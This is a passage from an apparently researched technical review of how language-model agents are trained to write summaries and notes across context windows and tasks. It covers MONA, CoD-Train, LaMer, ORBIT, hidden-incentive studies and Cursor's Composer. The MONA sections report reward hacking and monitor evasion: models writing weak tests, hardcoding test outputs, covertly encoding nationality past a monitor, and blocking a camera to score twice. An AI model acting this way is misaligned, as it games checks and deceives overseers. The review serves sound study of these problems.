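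They argue that this violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations don't depend on the policy. This claim goes too far, because any agent influences what it observes. An agent that opens different files reads different text, and the policy gradient allows for this. Lu and colleagues derive the exact gradient for a relay with summaries. The practical difficulty is that PPO collects attempts with the old weights, then corrects for changes in the probability of each action but not for changes in which contexts the agent reaches. Summaries may make this problem worse, because a small update to the weights can change most of a successor's context.

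Their consistency loss penalizes the model for acting differently with and without the full record:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{0:t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the compressed context at turn $t$ and $h_{0:t}$ is everything since the start of the task. Because the comparison always uses the original record, it can detect a fact that disappeared several boundaries ago, which RECAP's comparison can't. But the formula does not hold the full-record side fixed, as RECAP does. If the training code follows the formula, the model can also reduce the loss by changing how it acts with the full record to match how it acts with a summary.

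FoldAct also gives summaries a reward of their own. A summary written before there is any information to summarize gets −0.2, and one that the agent used in a successful attempt gets +0.2, so the second reward still depends on the successor's success. Shao and colleagues calculate separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, because summaries might make up only a tenth of the text and so get a tenth of the training signal. CompactionRL instead counts every token equally. Shao and colleagues' experiments do not test the effect of separate losses alone.

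They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Without the consistency loss, its responses became long and repetitive after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With the loss, responses stayed between about 1,200 and 1,400 tokens and training remained stable. The comparison shows one run of each kind, so it's weak evidence about how often such collapses happen. With the loss, a score for overlap with the right answer rose from 34.9 to 38.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but fell from 33.3 to 32.9 on PopQA, which asks for single facts.

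The loss also increased the time for a training step from 98 to 934 seconds, because the model had to process the full record again for each turn used in training. Jiang and colleagues, who compact at most three times per attempt, report that RECAP takes about as long to train as GRPO.

### Training a separate context manager

Another way to avoid training a model on its own summaries is to have a different model write them. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to manage the context of an agent whose weights never change. Their system, AdaCoM, reverses the setup of Wu and colleagues' ReSum, which trained the agent and kept the summarizer fixed.

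Before each of the agent's steps, the manager receives the context as a numbered list of messages. It can rewrite, merge or delete any of them, or leave the context alone. It gives a short reason for each edit, and the harness removes these reasons before the agent reads the result. The agent then takes a step, and its output joins the list.

The manager's reward still depends largely on the agent's final answer, so AdaCoM doesn't free the training signal from success. Yi and colleagues add smaller rewards for individual steps. The manager loses reward if the context grows past its limit, if its edits have an invalid format, or if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, which suggests that the manager deleted something useful. On BrowseComp-Plus it also gains reward when the agent's next search finds a document known to contain relevant evidence. The trainer normalizes the two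 kinds of reward separately and adds them:

$$A_{i,t} = A^R_i + \alpha\, A^Q_{i,t}$$

$A^R_i$ is the usual group advantage for the result of attempt $i$, and $A^Q_{i,t}$ compares the reward at step $t$ with all the step rewards in the group. The factor $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When every attempt in a group has the same result, the step rewards are the only training signal.

Yi and colleagues trained a separate manager for each of four agents and tested them on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs and the average length of the context after an edit by the trained manager. In the summaries-only column, the trained manager had to summarize after every step and could make no other edits.

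| Agent | No manager | Untrained manager | Trained, summaries only | Trained, free edits | Context after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1.9K |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 18.6 | 28.0 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3.4K |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5.2K |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7.0K |
| Average | 24.2 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 33.6 | |

Training the manager mattered, since the untrained version lowered the average score. The freedom to choose edits also mattered, mainly for the two agents that were strongest on their own. For GLM-4.5-Air, summarizing after every step lowered the score, and even the full method gained only about four questions.

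The last column shows that the managers kept the most text for the agents that scored best without help and the least for those that scored worst. Yi and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and reliability: raw text preserves detail, but beyond some length it makes an agent's reasoning worse. For example, without a manager, 42.6% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's tool calls on an average task repeated earlier ones. The behaviour that the full history produces is a poor standard for such an agent. A summary that faithfully preserved that behaviour would lead the successor to keep repeating searches, and a distortion reward would reinforce the repetition.

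The trained managers also worked to some extent with agents they hadn't trained with. Of 28 such pairings, 23 outperformed the agent alone, and transfer worked best between agents with similar scores. Yi and colleagues did not test AdaCoM on coding, and it requires an extra model call for every step the agent takes.

### MONA: short-sighted training with an overseer's approval

The methods so far try to make the training signal for summaries more accurate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues limited how far a reward reaches for a different reason, to prevent reward hacking. Training on a relay reward is outcome-only training, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, lists such training as a cause of reward hacking in long tasks because it leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

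*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a remedy that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes among its mitigations. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each step can look harmless and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

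Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected later ones:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the sum over later steps and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big)$$

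Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the target as a human's sense of whether an action is generally good. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. This works only if the approval does not depend on what the action actually leads to.

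An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could earn more reward by setting that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in ordinary training, an action carries incentives to control all later states and rewards, while under MONA the incentives are limited to the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

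### What MONA prevented in three test environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA led to lower measured reward but better code, as judged by the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

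The second environment is close to a handoff. A model reads a loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The model then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The environment is built so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

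Ordinary training gave the first step credit for the final decision, as a relay reward would, and the model learned to pass on the nationality without stating it. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the rewritten text described the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The decisions were more accurate than the permitted information allows, and the monitor almost never flagged anything. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality label in an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply. The change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

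The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The attempt ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and score twice. A fully short-sighted agent did the intended task, while agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

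They also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the outcome served as the approval for the rewriting step. Because the copy was frozen, the two steps could not learn to coordinate. Reward hacking still came back, because the first step learned which tone of writing led the copy to the rewarded decision.

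### The cost of MONA and the follow-up work

MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and an overseer would not have approved in advance. A MONA agent almost by definition earns less measured reward than one trained on the full sum of rewards, and it is better only where the measured reward is misleading. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, for which they prefer monitoring and fixing hacks as they appear.

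It also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer can give approval by how much they rely on results. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues used this version in most experiments and expect it to suit many cases. In the version that relies most on results, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

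Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this range in the grid environment. In the data released with MONA, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of attempts and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath replaced the MONA agent's exact approval signal, which was calculated from the environment, with two small classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval signal.

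The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack. Training was also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a learned overseer would keep MONA's protection once the agent became competent.

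### If a MONA step ended at a context boundary

Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath ended a step at the point where a context window fills up, so what follows is inference from their results and from the work on relays.

Suppose each segment of a relay counts as one step. The trainer would give every token in segment $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r^I_i + r^A_i - b_i$$

where $r^I_i$ scores the state of the work when the window closes, $r^A_i$ is the overseer's judgement of that work and of the summary, and $b_i$ is a baseline. The relay's final result would enter only as the immediate reward of the last segment. The incentivized episode of every earlier instance would end at its own boundary.

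In the accounting example, scoring the first instance only on its own work gave no gradient for better notes, but an overseer's approval would supply one. If an overseer who has read the full history scores careful notes 0.8 and careless ones 0.3, the gradient is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, and careful notes become more common. If the scores are consistent, the successor's luck adds no noise. However, the gradient's direction depends entirely on the overseer. If the overseer prefers brevity and scores careful notes 0.1 lower than careless ones, the gradient is $-0.025$, and training makes the notes worse even if every successor fails.

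An overseer that grades summaries has an advantage over most overseers because it can compare each summary with the record it replaces. The model that graded summaries for Li and colleagues did something similar, but it also read the successor's work. Under MONA, the overseer would have to grade without seeing that work. Grading the output of a fixed successor that starts from the summary would not be safe either, as the frozen decision-maker in the loan task showed. Methods that evaluate a summary by sampling new continuations, such as *ContextPilot*, rely on this kind of evidence.

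A fidelity reward like RECAP's would not offer MONA's protection. In the loan task, the developers wanted the rewritten text to leave out nationality. But if a model would use nationality when given the original application, a rewrite that let its successor do the same would have low distortion, so RECAP would reward the leak.

If MONA's steps ended at context boundaries, agents could still learn reward hacks that fit within one window. In a window of 80,000 tokens, for example, an agent can write weak tests and then write code that passes them. Li and colleagues' agents compacted only about once per attempt, so most of their relays would contain just two steps. MONA would remove the incentive only for hacks that need cooperation across the boundary, such as notes with a hidden signal for the successor. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately,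 and a full context window may be too large.

Training on an overseer's approval instead of a successor's success would probably make notes less tailored to their reader. AdaCoM's managers learned from the agents' results to keep three or four times as much text for GLM-4.5-Air as for DeepSeek-V3. An overseer would have to know about this difference beforehand to approve of it.

A trainer could also give a segment credit for the next segment's result but not for later ones. This would apply a version described by Farquhar and colleagues, which optimizes over a fixed number of steps and uses approval for the rest. CompactionRL's factor for early segments is a weaker restriction because it never reaches zero, so some incentive to influence distant results remains.

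Even a strict cut at the boundary would control only what training rewards. The same weights produce every segment and are still trained on the final result in the last one, so habits learned there could carry over to earlier segments. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar concern about MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, though a model may still pursue them for reasons that don't come from its reinforcement learning.

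## Rewarding an episode for success on later tasks

A relay reward is based only on results up to the end of one task. But many agents do a series of tasks in the same place, such as repairs to a single program, and what they learn during one task can help with later ones. Suppose the accounting program's tests run only after a particular setup command. An agent that discovers the command while fixing the leap-year bug, and writes it down, saves time on every later repair. A trainer can reward the discovery and the note by giving them credit for the results of those repairs.

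### How CoD-Train alternates tasks and notes

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained a model this way at Alibaba. Their method, CoD-Train, joins several episodes into one training sequence. An episode in reinforcement learning is one run from a starting state to an end. CoD-Train uses two kinds. In a solve-task episode, the model attempts a new task. In an update-context episode, it reads its old notes, the transcript of the latest attempt, the reward and any feedback from the environment, and then writes new notes. The harness adds these notes to the system prompt of the next attempt, and nothing else carries over. Each episode is therefore a separate instance, and the notes work as a handoff between tasks.

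The prompts tell the model that more tasks are coming. The prompt for an attempt mentions that information gathered along the way may help with similar tasks later, and the prompt for writing notes describes the whole sequence.

In training, each sequence had four tasks in one environment, and the trainer ran eight sequences for each set of tasks. Number the tasks from 0 to $S-1$. Let $r^x_l$ be the reward for task $l$, and let $r^z_j$ be a small reward for writing the notes just before task $j$ in the required format. The returns are

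$$R^x_j = \frac{1}{S-j} \sum_{l=j}^{S-1} r^x_l, \qquad R^z_j = \frac{1}{S-j+1}\Big(r^z_j + \sum_{l=j}^{S-1} r^x_l\Big)$$

$R^x_j$ is the return for the attempt at task $j$, and $R^z_j$ is the return for the notes that precede it. Both average the episode's own reward with the rewards of the tasks that follow. The advantage is the return minus the average return at the same position in the eight sequences.

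Suppose the first attempt in one sequence fails, but the agent learns how the environment works and records it in its notes, and the other three attempts succeed. In another sequence, the first attempt succeeds by luck and the rest fail. The first attempt's return is 0.75 in the first sequence and 0.25 in the second. If the group average is 0.5, training makes the failed first attempt's actions more likely and the successful first attempt's actions less likely, which is the opposite of what training on single tasks would do.

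Each task has its own reward, so a longer sequence of tasks gives more training signals, while a longer chain of handoffs within one task adds noise to a single result. An episode's return also excludes rewards from before it began.

Dividing by the number of remaining tasks departs from the exact gradient of the total number of successes, which would use the sum of the remaining rewards. Averaging shrinks the first attempt's return to a quarter of that sum and leaves the last attempt's unchanged. Like CompactionRL's factor for early segments, this keeps the sign of each advantage but slows learning in early episodes. Chen and colleagues suspect that plain averaging will cause problems in much longer sequences, and suggest a discount or a limited window of later tasks.

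They also point out that the baseline doesn't account for differences in the inherited notes. Eight attempts at the same position start from eight different sets of notes, so an attempt that inherits good notes tends to get a positive advantage whatever it does with them. This is harmless on average but adds noise when the group is small.

Training was unstable at first in one environment, where the average advantage per token was negative and kept falling. Advantages within a group sum to zero over episodes, so a negative average over tokens means the worse episodes had more tokens. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each token's contribution by $\exp(A/T)$, where $A$ is its advantage and $T$ is a number chosen for each batch to bring the average back towards zero. At the smallest value they allow, $T = 0.8$, a token with an advantage of +0.5 has a weight of 1.87 and one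 with −0.5 has a weight of 0.54.

### Results on tasks with hidden rules

Notes are useful only if a task is hard to solve without them. Chen and colleagues warn that if an agent can earn full reward from scratch, CoD-Train may turn into ordinary training on single tasks. They therefore built environments with rules that the agent can't know in advance.

In FrozenLake-Obscure, the agent has six steps to reach a goal on a small grid without falling into a hole. Its four actions are labelled only by number, and each environment randomly assigns them to up, down, left and right, giving 24 possible assignments. If holes surround the starting square on three sides, an agent without notes fails on its first move 75% of the time. In Alchemy-Random, the agent combines elements with made-up names to produce a target element, and has to discover which pairs react.

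Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on FrozenLake-Obscure. Its success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task of a sequence and from about 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gain from the first task to the fourth grew from about 10 points to 31. The same pattern held on larger grids and in sequences of eight tasks.

In one printed example, the agent explored by moving left and back to the right before going to the goal, using five moves where at least three were necessary. Its notes gave the meaning of all four actions, although these moves revealed only three of them. The model may have worked out "up" by elimination or copied it from earlier notes. In an example from Alchemy-Random, the notes list the same recipes three times, once as a plan for the target of the task just finished, although the prompt asks for concise notes that help with other tasks.

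Training on FrozenLake-Obscure also improved the model on Alchemy-Random and a simulated computer terminal, which it had not trained on. Chen and colleagues urge caution about the terminal result. The model did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks in a sequence were mostly unrelated. The terminal notes printed in the paper recommend standard commands for copying and unzipping files, which the model presumably already knew.

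The experiments do not include a model trained on single tasks, so it is unclear how far the first-task score of 45% falls below what such training would reach. They also do not include a run that trains each attempt on its own result and uses later rewards to train only the notes. The gain on the fourth task could come from attempts that explore for the benefit of later ones, from better notes, or from better use of the notes.

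### Several attempts at the same task

Two other methods repeat one task instead of moving to a new one. They belong to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. The model adapts in its context window, without any change to its weights. Comparing these methods with ordinary training shows more clearly what the model gives up in an early attempt.

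Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, describe a method called LaMer. (Three of its developers, Jiang, Moor and Brbić, later developed RECAP.) The agent gets up to three attempts and stops when it succeeds. After a failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the earlier transcripts and reflections in its context. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

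$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt, and $N$ is the maximum number of attempts. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, normally 0.6, sets how much later attempts count. The reflection is trained on the reward of the attempt that follows it.

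Suppose an agent can play its first attempt cautiously, with a 50% chance of success, or use it to explore, with a 40% chance. If it fails, a second attempt succeeds 30% of the time after cautious play and 90% of the time after exploration. If only the first attempt's reward counts, caution is better. If the second attempt's reward also counts, discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the expected return is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.59$ for caution and $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 0.72$ for exploration. Exploration is better when $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ exceeds about 0.26.

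The table shows the percentage of tasks that LaMer and GiGPO solved within one, two and three attempts, using the same 4-billion-parameter model. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that trains on independent attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
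| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer's first attempt was 7.9 points worse than GiGPO's on MineSweeper and 5.6 points worse on Webshop, but by the third attempt it was ahead by 19.3 and 13.9 points. (The paper's abstract swaps these two gains.) LaMer's model may have given up early success to gather information, or it may have had less practice at first attempts, since it trained on eight per task and GiGPO's model trained on 24. The Sokoban results make the first explanation more likely. LaMer had the same practice gap there, but its first attempt was no worse. The whole Sokoban board is visible from the start, so exploring reveals little, whereas MineSweeper and Webshop hide information that the agent has to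 uncover.

The best value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ also depended on the task. It was about 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for MineSweeper.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether later attempts need the full transcript. With only the reflections in context, the success rate within three attempts was 56.4% on Sokoban, 80.5% on MineSweeper and 92.8% on Webshop. With only the transcripts, it was 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. Reflections alone also did better than reflections and transcripts together, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. An attempt that sees only reflections is close to a handoff, so on these tasks a short note helped the next attempt more than the full transcript did. Training took about twice as long as with GiGPO because attempts at the same task have to run one after another.

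Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler design, called ORBIT, in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. The agent makes three attempts at a task in one window of about 32,000 tokens, which keeps the full transcript, and writes no separate reflections. The reward is the number of successes, from 0 to 3, and every token in all three attempts gets the same advantage. Since there is no context boundary, the same instance explores and benefits from the exploration.

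The three methods divide the credit as follows.

| Method | Sequence of episodes | What carries over | Reward that trains an early attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoD-Train | Different tasks in one environment | Rewritten notes | Average of its own and all later results |
| LaMer | One task, until the first success | Transcripts and reflections | Its own result, plus 0.6 of the next and 0.36 of the one after |
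| ORBIT | One task, three times | Full transcript | Total number of successes |

Chen and colleagues tried undivided credit like ORBIT's in early experiments on FrozenLake-Obscure and could not train effectively with it. They also say that all such methods stop at the first success, but ORBIT runs all three attempts. An early success therefore counts as much as a late one, and lowering the chance of success in the first attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the combined chances in the other two by more.

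Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. On the third attempt, the ORBIT model solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 45% for a model trained on single attempts and 22% for the untrained model. On Mastermind, the ORBIT model solved 59%, the single-attempt model 21% and the untrained model 27%. The evidence that ORBIT increases exploration is weaker. On the second attempt after a failed first, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new states, compared with 4.11 for the single-attempt model and 1.64 for the untrained model, so training on single attempts accounts for most of the increase.

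First-attempt success could fall in the largest ORBIT model, which has 14 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spend more of the early attempts gathering information. However, for this comparison they chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best third-attempt score, which favours checkpoints that do well late, regardless of their early scores.

### The 2020 study of hidden incentives

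CoD-Train, LaMer and ORBIT are designed to reward later results. In an earlier experiment, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a learner can start giving up present reward for future reward even when its own training counts only present reward. Their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studies algorithms that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they tested which changes to training would reveal it.

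Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. The reward at each step depends on its current move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. A policy gradient with $\gamma = 0$ trains it on immediate reward alone, so it should learn to defect, and it passes the test if it does.

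Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and after a fixed number of steps the algorithm replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, judged by their reward at the last step. It also randomly changes each learner's learning rate. Without the outer loop, the learners almost always defected. With it, they often cooperated when populations were large and replacements were frequent, although the reward and the inner training were the same. A separate test, in which a learner predicts numbers and can make later ones easier to predict, gave similar results.

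One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over more than one step. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a policy gradient that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. The learners cooperated only when that number was greater than one. This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it replaced learners after every step.

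The other explanation is that current and past cooperation are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its current reward is higher and selection favours it. To isolate this effect, they ran Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each move from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated, though this happened only from a specially chosen starting point.

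Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step, so that the learner that takes its place benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, except in small populations with replacement at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests change faster and further, and context swapping did little to stop this. Krueger and colleagues think the remedy doesn't suit that setting because the copies of the environment become increasingly different. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later treats context swapping as one instance of a general approach that estimates an action's value without the effects the designer doesn't want the agent to use.

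The study's set-up resembles a common way of developing models, although it did not involve relays. Suppose a trainer cuts credit at every context boundary, as a version of MONA might, and then keeps whichever checkpoint completes the most relays. This selection favours checkpoints whose early segments help later ones, even though no gradient rewarded that help. Scoring each segment only on its own work wouldn't fully remove this bias, because a checkpoint that writes better notes also inherits better notes. A remedy similar to context swapping would be to start each segment from notes written by another candidate checkpoint. The effect would probably be smaller than in the study, because picking one checkpoint from a few dozen is much weaker selection than repeated replacement among hundreds of learners.

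### Later tests with language models

No one seems to have fully replicated the prisoner's dilemma test with language models. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, takes up the test for language models. A system that passes would be "consequence-blind", meaning that it doesn't act to influence its environment for later gain. A commenter on the post notes that a language model can make the moves of a far-sighted player because it is imitating one, and that this is hard to distinguish from the model being far-sighted itself. The 2020 learners, each a single number, didn't pose this difficulty. The commenter suggests testing on material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language.

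In an early experiment on a related question, Murphy and others looked for signs that fine-tuned language models steer towards later outcomes. They expected to find some because fine-tuning with human feedback scores whole responses instead of single tokens.

Ordinary training on text also creates a small version of this incentive, because a model's computation at one token can help it predict later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates the training gradient into a part that improves the immediate prediction and a part that comes from effects on later predictions. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the immediate part was larger throughout training. This result is about predicting tokens in text, where no reward depends on a later attempt or task.

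## Summary training in commercial coding models

Companies that sell coding agents have also trained models across context boundaries, but most publish only a sentence or two about how. The main exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In March 2026 it described how it trains its coding model, Composer, to summarize its work during reinforcement learning. The results are self-reported, and some come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat.

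### How the final reward reaches Composer's summaries

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes additional pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in the same harness that its customers use. Cursor introduced self-summarization, in which the working model compacts its own context, in the previous version, Composer 1.5.

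In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Composer summarizes its context. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens. The harness then inserts a request for a summary, and Composer gets scratch space to think before writing one. The next window starts with the summary and some conversation state, including the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far.

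In training, one rollout covers the whole chain of context windows, and the trainer applies the final reward to every token Composer wrote in it, including the summaries. This is a relay reward with equal credit for every segment, as in SUPO. Cassano and Rush say this required no significant changes to training, as one would expect from Lu and colleagues' derivation.

The harness determines when Composer summarizes, so the model can't learn to delay its summaries the way Ma and colleagues' search agent did under equal credit. Cassano and Rush don't say whether they weight the loss by token or by segment, a choice that mattered a great deal in CompactionRL.

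Cursor compares several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, but it doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight chains solve a task, and seven get a reward of 0.99 while one gets 0.97 because it took longer. The slower chain is only 0.0175 below the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation would give it an advantage of −2.65. Every token in the chain, including its summaries, would then get a large penalty for a small delay.

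Cursor also keeps chains in its training data when they exceed the maximum length, whereas SUPO masks them. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests, and self-summarization makes such chains less common.

Cursor's servers can load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so later tokens come from a version closer to the one the trainer is updating. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the model during training, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a session might take five to ten minutes or longer and that new weights arrived about every five to ten minutes. On a long task, the instance that continues from a summary can therefore run on newer weights than the instance that wrote it.

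### The cost of long attempts

Composer's reward depends on more than whether the code works. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalizes poor tool use, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It subtracts a cost for length:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted sum of the rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, so each extra unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the slope is 0.5 when $x$ is 3 and 0.1 when $x$ is 99.

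If $x$ covers the whole chain, as Cursor's definition of a rollout suggests, this penalty makes an early instance's reward depend on how much work its successors do. In the accounting example, suppose every successor eventually finds the failing leap-year test, but those with careless notes need ten more commands. A reward of 0 or 1 would be the same for both kinds of notes, so it would not favor careful ones. With the length penalty, careful notes lead to a slightly higher reward. This difference would be smaller in a very long relay, where extra commands are penalized less.

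The penalty for unfinished to-do items may work similarly. An instance can write a to-do list that its successor inherits. If Cursor applies the penalty to the whole chain, the first instance loses reward when the second leaves the list unfinished.

### Self-summary against a tuned prompt

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a highly tuned compaction prompt on hard software engineering tasks. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections describing what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. They tested both methods with compaction triggered at 80,000 tokens and at 40,000, which makes summaries more frequent. They report that in both cases Composer's summaries reduced the error from compaction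 by 50% while using one-fifth of the tokens.

A 50% reduction can be large or small in absolute terms. If the tuned prompt scored six points below an agent that never had to compact, self-summary would improve the score by three points, but if the gap were one point, the improvement would be only half a point.

Composer also had an advantage in the test beyond the quality of its summaries. It had practised working from its own short summaries, while the tuned prompt gave it long, structured ones that it had probably seen less often. As in the runs where Li and colleagues left summary tokens out of training, some of the improvement may come from Composer learning to use summaries rather than to write them.

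Composer's short summaries contrast with CompactionRL, where training on summary tokens made summaries longer. Cassano and Rush credit the brevity to Composer learning which information is valuable, though the length penalty may also have encouraged it. But the 5,000-token summaries came from a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether training shortened Composer's own summaries.

The table shows Cursor's March 2026 benchmark results, as success rates in percent, for Composer, its earlier versions, its base model and two competitors. CursorBench is a private set of tasks from sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its median task has 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public SWE-bench sets.

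| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

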